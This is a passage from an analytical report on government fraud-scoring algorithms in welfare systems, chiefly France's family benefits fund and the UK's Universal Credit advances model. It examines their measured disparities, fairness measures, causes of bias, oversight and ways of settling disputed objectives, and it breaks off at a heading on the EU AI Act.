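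Greater accuracy could thus remove much of the disparity, and it would also spare people who had done nothing wrong. A twofold gap would remain because the base rates differ. The gap between 27% and 49% also does not prove that the model's predictions for single parents are wrong. A ranking selects the households with the highest predicted risk, and single parents more often combine several of the features that raise it.

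The working group expected single parents' share of checks to fall from about 50% to between 40% and 43% if the fund checked the top 5% of households instead of the top 1%. But the total number of checks would rise from 138,000 to 690,000, so about four times as many single parents would be checked. The change might therefore satisfy a critic who objects to single parents' share of the checks, but not one who worries about the burden on them.

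The claimants argue that the state made these benefits complicated and cannot use the resulting mistakes to justify checking poor people more often. The fund can reply that it did not write the rules and has a duty to pay the correct amounts under them. It can add that its checks target overpayments and fall more heavily on some households because their benefits are complicated. Both sides could accept every figure in the study and still disagree about whether this justifies the unequal checks. Committee members told the fund that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness and that it would have to choose one, but neither set of minutes records a choice.

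The fund also had to choose which mistakes to look for. Some committee members asked why the model searched only for overpayments, when households can also receive too little. The fund answered that claimants or its offices eventually correct about 90% of underpayments, compared with 40% of overpayments. That is a good reason if the aim is to correct as many mistakes as possible, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks a poor household's missing money matters more than the state's. A check that begins with a suspected overpayment will find underpayments only by chance. The €600 minimum was another choice. The working group asked how a €1,000 minimum would change who gets high scores, but the fund could not tell without building another model, which it considered too much work.

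## The United Kingdom: measured disparities that the department judged acceptable

While France's fund was defending its scores in court, Britain's DWP was answering criticism from MPs and campaigners about its model for Universal Credit advances. In July 2025 DWP published figures showing that the model flagged some groups far more often than others, but it concluded there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". It promised to retrain the model and kept using it in the meantime.

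### Why advances attract fraud

A new claimant can receive an advance of up to their estimated first payment. They normally have up to 24 months to repay it, without interest, through deductions from later payments, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 27326* (2026). In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, an average of about £570.

Deductions recover an advance only if the claimant stays on the benefit, and someone who applies under a stolen identity can take the money and disappear. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), the National Audit Office reported in 2020 that there had been about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the 18 months after DWP began taking requests online. Before it had the model, DWP paid an advance only after the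 claimant attended a face-to-face appointment. Since 2021 the model has been one of several data checks that let most people skip the appointment.

The model was trained on the outcomes of earlier requests and estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent when it arrives. DWP does not disclose which features the model uses or how many requests it flags, arguing that these details would help fraudsters.

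### How DWP compares the model with chance

DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group of requests the model rated low-risk, so DWP also sees some of the fraud the model missed. To measure performance, DWP combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions" into one random sample. It found that staff refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in this sample.

The figure of 2.9 makes sense if DWP sampled the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, say one in a hundred, or weighted the results as if it had. The sample then represents all scored requests, and 2.9 is the model's precision (the refusal rate for high-risk requests) divided by the base rate (the refusal rate for all scored requests). An unweighted sample split evenly between the two groups could not give a ratio above two, because even if staff refused none of the low-risk requests, the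 overall refusal rate would be half the high-risk rate.

DWP has published this ratio but neither of the two rates behind it. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be fraudulent and 94% legitimate. If 20% of all requests were fraudulent, 58% of flagged requests would be. The model would outperform chance by the same factor in both cases, but an honest applicant would think much worse of it in the first.

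### How the first analysis became public

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, made many freedom-of-information requests before a National Audit Office report confirmed in July 2022 that DWP was using machine learning on advances. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the government refused to publish the results of its trials. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, then concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP told the committee that the pilot "did not work very well at first". According to the Public Law Project, DWP also promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023–24 accounts.

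The accounts appeared in July 2024 without the promised analysis. The Public Law Project sent DWP a formal letter threatening legal action on behalf of another charity, the Work Rights Centre. The Public Law Project eventually obtained the analysis, which DWP had carried out that February, through a freedom-of-information request.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an 11-page DWP document that reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in who was flagged and in how often the flags were right. DWP blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model flagged more often. DWP had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but it still reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", because a person made every decision.

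### The figures published in July 2025

The next assessment covered April 2024 to March 2025 and included numbers. DWP compared each group with the largest group of its kind. In the table, 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
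| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people over 65 comes from only 0.1% of the data. Most pensioners cannot claim Universal Credit, and those who can are in unusual circumstances, such as having a younger partner. The results for 55- to 65-year-olds are more worrying, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be right.

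DWP called an outcome "good" if the last two columns were consistent, meaning that a group was both flagged more often and refused more often once flagged, or less often on both. By this test the model did well for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. It did badly for people over 44 and for non-UK nationals, and DWP admitted that for the older groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

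This is an odd test of fairness. The model failed it on nationality even though flags were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, as someone who cares about equal precision would want. The model passed on couples, although a flag against a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as one against a single person. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 requests from single people and staff refuse 40 of those flagged. At DWP's ratios, it would flag 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and staff would refuse about eight. It would then have wrongly flagged 75 couples but only 60 single people, despite flagging fewer couples overall. The real numbers depend on the model's precision, which is unpublished, but couples are wrongly flagged at a higher rate if staff refuse more than about 21% of the flagged requests from single people.

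Some conclusions hold without the missing rates. If a group is flagged 2.8 times as often and those flags are correct less often, its members must be wrongly flagged at least 2.8 times as often per head. By Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, the model was biased against 55- to 65-year-olds by a factor of at least 2.8 and against non-UK nationals by a factor of about 2.3. Amsterdam had tried to correct its first model because of a 30% gap.

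### The groups DWP could not test

Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded, and fewer than 70% of the people flagged by the model had done so. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP measured. It also could not test groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

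DWP warned that the other groups in the table could not serve as proxies for protected groups. A reported illness may not amount to a disability, and many couples who claim together are not married. DWP also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so a disparity by nationality can raise a question of race discrimination.

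Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then used this as an excuse. DWP's caution about unreliable survey answers is reasonable, but it could use grouped data from a statistics office instead, as the Dutch student grant audit did.

### From the disparities to "minimal concerns"

DWP considered these results alongside four other factors: the size of the fraud, the model's performance, human review and the effect on honest applicants. Each factor depends partly on a value judgement.

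DWP first cited its duty to protect public money. It argued that it could not do nothing, and that verifying everyone's circumstances before paying would inconvenience far more honest people. It estimated that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the money paid out. Whether a loss of that size justifies scoring every request depends on priorities, and the estimate is too imprecise to help much. DWP can fairly reply that its controls keep fraud low.

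DWP credited the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but the model's own contribution seems to have been small. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote in a letter to the committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Other controls had prevented much more fraud. He added that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests were fraudulent. The model's control group could provide a rough figure, though staff reviewing requests quickly will miss some fraud.

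DWP relied on the comparison with chance as evidence of the model's performance. Flagging the riskiest requests spares most applicants a check, but the remaining checks fall more heavily on some groups. DWP judged that the overall saving justified the unequal burden, the same trade-off that FNV had rejected in Rotterdam. The figure of 2.9 also does not show how much fraud the model finds, because that depends on how many requests it flags. If it flags 1% of requests, it catches only about 2.9% of the fraudulent ones.

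DWP called human review "the ultimate safeguard". Its reviewers are better protected from bias than most because they do not know why they have received a case. But a reviewer can only prevent a wrong refusal, and by then the applicant has already been singled out. Relying on review therefore treats the refusal as the harm and the flag as more or less harmless, much as Sweden's agency did. The safeguard also depends on how well staff can judge a request within a day. Neil Couling, DWP's director general for services and fraud, recalled in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025) that earlier reviews of pandemic claims had found puzzlingly little fraud. DWP's analysts told him that their own sampling was much more detailed.

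Flagged applicants whose requests staff approved waited a median of one day for their money, whereas people whom no fraud control had flagged usually got it the same day. DWP considered this effect minimal. Most people would probably agree, although a day can matter to someone who needs an advance to buy food. The median does not show the longest delays, and it excludes honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused. DWP counts those refusals, which are the worst mistakes, as correct flags.

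Finally, DWP decided that it could keep using the model while trying to repair it. With the same figures, it could instead have suspended the model until retraining had reduced the disparities.

### The dispute over proportionality and secrecy

The Public Law Project focused on that last decision. Its researcher Caroline Selman accused DWP of a "hurt first, fix later" approach, and later argued that savings of less than £5 million raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. Trendall calculated that the refusals amounted to less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. DWP replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". Asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost, it did not answer. The Public Accounts Committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, had asked how DWP could know the model was good value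 without estimating its cost, and Schofield had replied that it was a small part of a wider effort to test new methods.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the group's announcement of a report on the department's models, called the advances model "riddled with algorithmic bias". This goes further than the evidence, because a disparity in flags can have a legitimate explanation. But DWP had not publicly explained most of the disparities and had gone to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

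In December 2025, Couling told the committee that the model flagged pensioners because they could not normally claim Universal Credit, though some could through a younger partner. The MP Sarah Olney pointed out that the problem began at age 45. Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners. This may account for some cases, but DWP has not shown that it accounts for the disparity. Couling said the model similarly flagged non-UK nationals because many people from abroad are not entitled to the benefit, and it also flagged residents who are. DWP was retraining the model to make fewer such mistakes.

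Couling had also renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment. He argued that the usual equality analysis does not suit fraud models, because fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics. For example, someone might falsely claim to be disabled to get more money, and a model that caught such people would appear to target disabled claimants. The argument has some force, since fraudsters may lie about their nationality or age. It can explain why staff refuse more requests from a group, but the extra flags still burden the group's honest members just as much. Couling's example also does not fit the advances model, which was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness than those who did not.

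The change of name matters because the two assessments could reach different conclusions. An effective model, one that saves money and finds fraud efficiently, can still wrongly flag one group twice as often as another. Couling said that DWP should ask whether a model is better at finding fraudsters than at "snaring legitimate claimants", but the published ratios do not give the number of people in either category.

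On 10 July 2026 Schofield wrote to the committee about the next assessment, and in September the committee published the letter, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). DWP does not appear to have published a full 2025–26 assessment alongside the previous one. In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no figures, replying that DWP did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with treating a flag on an advance as a reason to check the request before payment. But when DWP measures the model's success, it describes requests refused by staff after such checks as "confirmed to be fraudulent".

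### The inquiry into nationality

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which checks that British public bodies respect the rights of European citizens under the Brexit agreements, investigated reports that the model disadvantaged certain nationalities. It visited DWP and saw classified information. In August 2026 it closed the case with no further action, and it gave its reasons in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model, that DWP had acted to identify and reduce possible inequalities, and that its safeguards were effective. It also took account of DWP's published assessment and of reports by the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner.

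The inquiry is some reassurance about direct discrimination, since an outside body saw evidence that DWP will not publish. It is weaker evidence about indirect discrimination. A model that does not use nationality can still disadvantage foreigners through other features, much as the Dutch student grant formula did. The IMA concluded that the European citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage, although DWP had reported that non-UK nationals as a whole were flagged 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Both can be true if Europeans fare better than other foreigners, or if a flag does not count as a disadvantage. It is unclear from the published summary which of these the IMA had in mind, and the summary does not cover other foreigners.

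### Why the model stayed in use

The size of the disparities does not explain why Britain kept its model when others did not. Sweden's agency withdrew a model whose disparity by foreign background was similar to the British model's disparity for non-UK nationals.

DWP had a better argument than some of the other authorities that it had done little harm, because a short payment delay is much less intrusive than a home visit from a Dutch investigator. DWP could also point to a benefit, whereas Amsterdam's pilot did not show that Smart Check outperformed its caseworkers. This comparison makes DWP look somewhat better than it should, because Amsterdam compared its model with experienced staff, while DWP compared its own with chance. DWP has not published a test of whether the model finds fraud that its other controls would miss.

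DWP also faced less outside pressure. MPs could question officials and campaigners could obtain documents, but neither could order DWP to stop. The one regulator known to have examined nationality accepted DWP's assurances. No court appears to have ruled on whether the model is lawful. The legal disputes have mostly been about access to information, such as the complaint decided in ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), which concerned details that DWP had withheld. DWP was therefore left to weigh the disparities against its own interest in preventing fraud, and no independent body with the full figures has publicly reviewed its judgment.

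That balance may not be right for DWP's next use of the technology. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a whole claim is correct. DWP carried out about 900,000 of these reviews in a year. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". A median delay of one day is not evidence that these reviews do little harm to the people chosen for them.

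## Why the disparities arose, and which of them better prediction would remove

Only Amsterdam is known to have chosen a fairness measure and tested its system against that measure before relying on the results. Agencies elsewhere had no written measure, had a test but never ran it, or assessed fairness only after the system was in use.

| System | What it calculated or predicted | Source of labels | Written fairness measure | Main objectors | What happened |
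|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts, from averaged wages | None (fixed rule) | None known | Recipients | Ended in 2019, when the government conceded a test case |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fraud, from averaged wages | None (fixed rule) | None known | Accused claimants | Automatic findings ended in 2015 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Incorrect applications | Past applications | None known | Parents, data protection authority | Tax authority dropped the nationality indicator in 2018 |
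| SyRI | Suspicious combinations of records | Undisclosed | None known | Civil liberties groups, FNV | Court ruled against its legal basis in 2020 |
| Dutch student grants | Misuse of a grant | None (officials' rule) | None known | Students, lawyers | Minister suspended it in 2023 |
| Rotterdam | Breaches of welfare rules | Past investigations | Parity test in the code, never run | FNV, a civil rights group | City suspended it in 2021 |
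| Amsterdam | Applications worth investigating | Past investigations | Equal false positive share, chosen by the city | Participation Council | City stopped it after a pilot in 2023 |
| Sweden | Risky claims for parental benefit | Undisclosed | Limits on over-representation, set by the agency | Inspectorate, Amnesty International | Agency withdrew it in 2025 |
| France | Overpayments above €600 | Recorded overpayments | None known | 25 organisations | In use, court case pending |
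| UK advances | Fraudulent requests | Outcomes of earlier requests | Groups flagged more should be refused more, set by DWP | Public Law Project, Big Brother Watch | In use |

### Causes shown and causes only suspected

A cause counts as shown if someone traced an unequal burden to it, for example by changing one feature or comparing results before and after a correction. It counts as merely plausible if it could have produced the disparity but nobody has been able to check.

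| Cause | Shown | Only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unlawful rule | Robodebt, Michigan, Dutch childcare benefits | – |
| Labels from selective investigation | – | Rotterdam, Amsterdam |
| Proxies | Rotterdam, Dutch student grants | Sweden, UK |
| Benefit rules that lead some groups to make more errors | – | France, Rotterdam |
| Live data unlike training data | – | Amsterdam, France |
| Correction for one group only | Amsterdam (parents) | Amsterdam (women) |
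| Officials' choices after scoring | Dutch student grants | – |

Selective labels are the hardest cause to prove. Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained their models on selectively chosen cases, but to measure the effect of that selection, someone would have to train the same model on randomly chosen cases and compare the results.

Selective labels can also give a model the opposite bias to that of the caseworkers whose files it is trained on. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, whereas the first model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. Selective labels may have caused this reversal. Suppose caseworkers refer 100 Dutch applicants, many of them on thin grounds, and investigators find problems in 47 cases. They refer 100 non-Dutch applicants only when they have strong suspicions, and investigators find problems in 60. A model trained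 on those 200 files would rate non-Dutch applications as riskier, even if both groups make mistakes equally often. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Amsterdam.

The evidence on proxies is better because the Rotterdam reporters could change the language features and see how the scores changed, and the student grant auditors had data on students' origins. In France, a working group of the ethics committee of Cnaf, the benefits fund, looked for a hidden penalty on single parents in a feature that records whether the head of the household and any partner work. According to Cnaf, 98% of single parents fall into the model's baseline category for this feature, which has an odds ratio of 1. The feature therefore does not raise their scores, and their over-representation must come from other parts of the model.

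The fund attributes the disparity to complicated benefits, and its figures do show more overpayments among single parents. But a difference in error rates does not show what caused it. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records that the fund was still analysing why overpayments occurred. Committee members suggested that difficulty with paperwork was also to blame. In Sweden, error rates cannot explain why the model flagged women more often. A likelier explanation is that the model used a proxy for sex, but the agency kept the features secret.

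Amsterdam's training data contained far more problem cases than ordinary applications do, which probably explains the extra investigations, though not necessarily the reversed biases. The French model may develop a similar fault. The working group called it a transitional model because the fund had used data from before the government began pre-filling income declarations to build all of it, even the part for the months after that reform. If pre-filling prevents many of the old errors, inspectors using the model may keep looking for them.

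Failing to measure a group can let a disparity last for years, though it does not create the disparity. Cnaf confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Cnaf's later study found large disparities, and the working group asked it to analyse nationality and disability in the same detail as single parenthood. The Swedish government accepted that weak prevention at public agencies created a clear risk that discrimination would go undetected.

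### Who would object to perfect predictions

Suppose each system flagged every claim that was at fault and no others. The false positive rate would be zero in every group, and the share of each group flagged would equal its base rate. Any remaining objections would be to how the agency obtained correct information or what it did with it. No real system can predict this well, but imagining one helps separate technical failures from disagreements about aims.

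Accurate prediction would eliminate Robodebt's false debts, and Michigan's false findings of fraud if the system could also identify people's intentions correctly. The Australian government would lose the savings it had promised, which might most disappoint the people responsible for meeting that target. Some people with real debts would still object to how the government pursued repayment.

Perfect prediction would have made the Dutch childcare scandal worse, because the tax authority would have found every missing signature and late payment and demanded full repayment from more families. Removing nationality from the model would have stopped one form of discrimination, but the parents objected mainly to having to repay the full amount.

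The court objected to SyRI's secrecy and to the amount of data that agencies could combine, and greater accuracy would not have resolved either objection. A more accurate SyRI might well have needed even more personal data.

In Rotterdam, FNV objected that needless checks fell on particular groups. A perfect model would have removed this objection, because it would have prompted no needless checks. But people who misunderstood the reporting rules would still have faced penalties for honest mistakes, and the city would have caught more of these mistakes. If people with weak Dutch made them more often, the city would have continued to investigate those people more often.

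For student grants, perfect prediction would have ended home visits that found no misuse. Nobody knows whether it would also have equalised visits between students of different origins, because no one has measured how common misuse is in each group.

Better prediction should more or less remove the disparity between women and men in Sweden, since the random sample found similar rates of mistakes in both groups. Britain's published ratios allow a rough estimate for the advances model. A group's correct flags per head equal its rate of incorrect claims multiplied by the share of those claims that the model flags. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and their flags were 0.97 times as likely to lead to a refusal, so they had about 2.2 times as many refusals per head. People aged 55 to 65 had about 1.6 times as many refusals per head as people aged 35 to 44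 (2.80 × 0.58).

If staff were right to refuse those requests and the model's hit rate was the same in every group, these figures would be the ratios of the base rates. A perfect model would then still flag non-UK nationals 2.2 times as often as UK nationals, but the ratio for older claimants would fall from 2.8 to 1.6. The promised retraining could therefore considerably help older claimants while leaving the nationality gap almost unchanged. DWP has not published hit rates by group, so the real effect could be quite different.

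Amsterdam's original model flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.5 times as often as Dutch ones. If the labels were right, a perfect model would still have flagged them about 1.3 times as often, because the implied base rates were 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. It would have wrongly flagged no one, but some members of the Participation Council would still have objected to the city scoring applicants at all.

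If the model had made no mistakes, Amsterdam would also have had no reason to choose between the false positive share and the false discovery rate, because both would have been zero. The choice mattered only because the city had to decide how to distribute the model's mistakes. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments often prefer measures of how reliable a model's flags are, while civil rights groups often favour measures of who gets investigated. Better prediction lowers the stakes of this dispute, but governments still have to decide how to distribute any mistakes that remain.

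With better prediction, single parents in France would still be about twice as likely as other households to face a check, because overpayments are more common among them. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's claim that the fund discriminates directly would also remain, because it does not depend on the score's accuracy.

Some French deputies went further in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. If officials had no information or facts that might point to fraud, they would have to choose whom to check at random, ignoring family situation, household income and the benefits received. This would rule out even a perfectly accurate model that used those characteristics, unless its score counted as information pointing to fraud.

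The French fund would also have to decide which overpayments to pursue. It estimates that 18% of the 13.8 million households it pays, or about 2.5 million, have a lasting overpayment. The model prompted about 160,000 checks in 2024, and a perfect model would identify more than 15 times as many households. The fund could start with the largest sums or check a random selection, and these choices would burden different people.

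### What each kind of evidence can establish

Auditors can measure disparities only with the data they manage to get. Lighthouse Reports had the model in Rotterdam but no outcomes, and in Sweden it had outcomes without the model. Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests on its own records and gave them the totals, so they had to trust the city's figures. The city could not recreate the original split between its training and test data. Some results for the corrected model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although Lighthouse Reports considered them substantively the same.

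Agencies have the best data but also the strongest reasons to interpret it favourably. DUO checked only for direct discrimination, and Sweden's agency chose limits that its model would have passed. But self-assessments are not always lenient. Amsterdam stopped because of its own results, and the French fund's statisticians produced a study that the fund later called unreliable in court. The figures in a self-assessment may therefore deserve more trust than the conclusions the agency draws from them.

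Courts decide whether a disparity or an intrusion is justified. The SyRI court did so without seeing the model or requiring proof that it worked. The French claimants want a stricter approach, arguing that the GDPR requires the fund to prove its system is effective.

Many disputes end without a ruling on the central question. Australia conceded its test case and later settled, and the Swedish regulator, IMY, closed its inquiry once the agency stopped using the model.

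Public inquiries are better at explaining why officials acted as they did. The Robodebt commissioners could read internal documents and compare them with what officials told Cabinet. Their findings explain why the scheme continued despite so many warnings, but do not show whether it affected some ethnic groups more than others.

These bodies can reach different conclusions about the same system without contradicting each other. In Sweden, the inspectorate found unequal treatment, and the agency's data protection officer found no legal basis for profiling. According to Amnesty International, the agency replied that the inspectorate's analysis was flawed and rested on dubious grounds. That disagreement was about measurement, but when reporters later published their own figures, the agency did not dispute them. It argued that being selected was not a disadvantage, a claim that more data would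 not settle.

Britain's dispute is similar. DWP and the Public Law Project can accept the same ratios and still disagree about whether a short delay is a serious harm, or whether DWP should suspend the model during repairs. By contrast, the Dutch regulator could inspect the tax authority's systems to settle what nationality records they held.

### Rival explanations

These were in good part ordinary engineering failures. Averaging wages, setting a threshold badly and reducing comment fields to ones and zeros are technical mistakes with technical remedies. Robodebt's faulty formula alone produced unlawful claims against about 433,000 people, so it accounts for much of the known harm.

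Engineering error is a poor explanation for what happened in Australia and Rotterdam, because engineers normally test for serious faults and fix the ones they find. Australian officials knew before the launch that averaging gave the wrong amount in most cases, and Rotterdam never ran the bias test in its model's code. Explaining those decisions requires looking at the officials' incentives and at who could have stopped them. Engineering error also fits the French case poorly, because the fund's new model finds overpayments better than the old one, as the fund intended, and the organisations in the court case still want the scoring to end.

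Algorithms may also merely expose a bias that officials already had. Riksrevisionen (2026) examined seven Swedish state agencies, including the police, customs and the tax agency, and reported signs of ethnic discrimination in decisions at several of them. The agencies' preventive work was weak, and the state mostly acted in response to particular events. The French fund told its ethics committee that its model might prevent checks from depending only on inspectors' potentially biased criteria. The committee's minutes contain no measurements of how inspectors choose cases without the model.

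The few direct comparisons between algorithms and staff gave mixed results. Amsterdam found its first model more biased against vulnerable groups than its caseworkers were. In the Dutch student grant checks, by contrast, staff made the formula's disparity much larger. An agency that abandons a model therefore cannot assume that its staff will be fairer, and one that keeps a model needs to justify it by testing its own staff on comparable cases rather than by citing human bias in general.

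The most serious problem in generalising from these systems is that journalists and campaigners found them by looking for systems they suspected were harmful. A model that works well and attracts no complaints may never receive an outside audit. Ten cases chosen in this way can show that a particular failure happens, but not how often. A disparity on some measure is also unremarkable in itself, since almost any model will produce one when the groups it scores differ.

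The sample of known cases is biased in more than one direction. Amsterdam released its records at once, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city did so because it had worked hard to make its model fair. The sample therefore includes a city that was probably more careful than most, while more secretive agencies may have worse systems that nobody has been able to examine. Openness does not guarantee scrutiny either, since the bias in DUO's criteria went unnoticed for a long time even though the criteria were public.

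## Ways of settling a disputed objective, and how they have worked

Even after an agency fixes its labels, threshold and proxies, people who understand its system may still object to it. Someone then has to decide whose objections prevail, or change the task so that the decision matters less. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways of doing this, from banning particular variables to giving up prediction.

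### Banning variables and capping disparities

A fixed limit, such as a ban on a feature or a cap on how far outcomes for two groups may differ, settles part of the dispute before developers see any results. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) judged which features a city may use to select welfare recipients for re-examination, using Rotterdam's model as their case. Algorithm Audit, the foundation that later examined the Dutch student grant checks, convened them as an independent panel, and their advice was not binding.

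The panel's five members were Amsterdam's ombudsman, a researcher from Rotterdam's ombudsman office, an alderman from the city of Tilburg and two academics who work on technology and governance. No one was chosen as a welfare recipient, though Algorithm Audit had consulted residents beforehand about their experience of re-examinations. The members met in June 2023, and all approved the text that August. They recorded no dissent but added that individual statements did not necessarily reflect each member's view, so the unanimous approval may reflect compromises.

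They considered 17 features and accepted six: age, missed appointments, reminders to send information, participation in a back-to-work programme, household type, and whether the person was subject to a rule that lowers benefits for adults who share a home. The table gives some of their reasoning.

| Feature | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | Usable | Suggests that the person is not cooperating |
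| Age | Usable | Nobody chooses it, but cities already exempt pensioners from re-examination |
| Low literacy | Not usable | Stands in for origin, even if it predicts mistakes |
| Postcode | Not usable | Stands in for origin, and many people cannot choose where they live |
| Assertiveness | Not usable | Depends on a caseworker's impression |
| Sector of work experience | Not usable | The job market changes too much from year to year |

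The panel considered simpler rules but found that none worked for every feature. Banning characteristics that people cannot change would exclude age and allow postcode. Requiring features to be relevant would allow low literacy, because people who struggle to read probably make more mistakes on forms. The panel therefore weighed each feature's relevance against its risk of discrimination.

Their verdicts also depended on the assumption that a re-examination was a strict and stressful check. If the city had instead used it to help people correct their paperwork, they would have allowed more features, and low literacy could have become a good reason to contact someone. The list therefore did not settle the dispute over what re-examinations were for.

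A list of features also gives little control over the results. The panel accepted age, although Rotterdam's model had relied on it heavily after training on very few young people. France's family benefits fund removed family status from its model, but single parents still received at least 40% of the highest scores. The panel knew that approved features could cause problems, so it also recommended changing the risk profiles regularly and monitoring them with continuous random checks. It rejected Rotterdam's type of model altogether because the city could not explain to a claimant why hundreds of decision trees had selected her.

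A cap on disparities applies directly to a model's results, but someone has to choose which disparity to measure and how much of it to allow. Sweden's agency chose limits under which its model could flag one group at almost three times the rate of another, whereas Rotterdam planned to require statistical parity. A model that met Sweden's limits could therefore have failed Rotterdam's.

### Asking claimants and the public

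Consultation can show an agency which mistakes people mind most. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many more wrongful rejections they would accept for faster benefit decisions. Participants in the first two studies rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program), and those in the third chose between pairs of AI programs.

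| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Waiting time with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by AI | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks | 0–50% |
| Extra wrongful rejections by AI | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50% |
| Average trade accepted | 2.4 points of accuracy per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of time saved |

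Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the first study and 5.7 in the second. Some participants predicted the other group's answers instead of giving their own. In Britain, they earned a small bonus for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' predictions about non-claimants were close to correct. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, did not noticeably improve non-claimants' predictions.

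An average of everyone's answers can hide such a gap. Suppose a survey includes 80 non-claimants, whose average answer is 52, and 20 claimants, whose average is 46. The overall average is 50.8, so a government that follows the majority's apparent preference would introduce the AI program, even though the people whose benefits depend on it would, on average, rather deal with a public servant. A larger representative survey would give the same result more precisely. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong called it "a dangerous assumption" that average opinion reflects everyone's situation.

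In the third study, both groups gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as the other group did. This suggests that claimants care less about speed rather than more about errors, so faster decisions may appeal to them less than officials expect. Telling British participants that they could appeal to a human official did not significantly change their preferences.

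These surveys are a limited guide to fraud scoring because participants answered hypothetical questions about wrongful rejections, and people may feel differently about needless investigations. Answers also varied far more between individuals than between claimants and non-claimants. When the AI program was as fast and accurate as a public servant, British answers averaged 45.4 with a standard deviation of 28.7, so there must have been many claimants who preferred AI and many non-claimants who did not. Asking only claimants would give their views more weight but would not produce a single answer.

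An agency that consults people about a system also has to decide what to do if they oppose it. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check and continued after the council told it to stop. Dong and colleagues recommend involving claimants in the design of such systems, which would have given the council more influence over Smart Check's details but not necessarily over whether to build it. A veto would have let the council block the system, but it would also let the people an agency checks decide whether it may check them, which taxpayers could reasonably oppose.

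### What the EU AI Act requires

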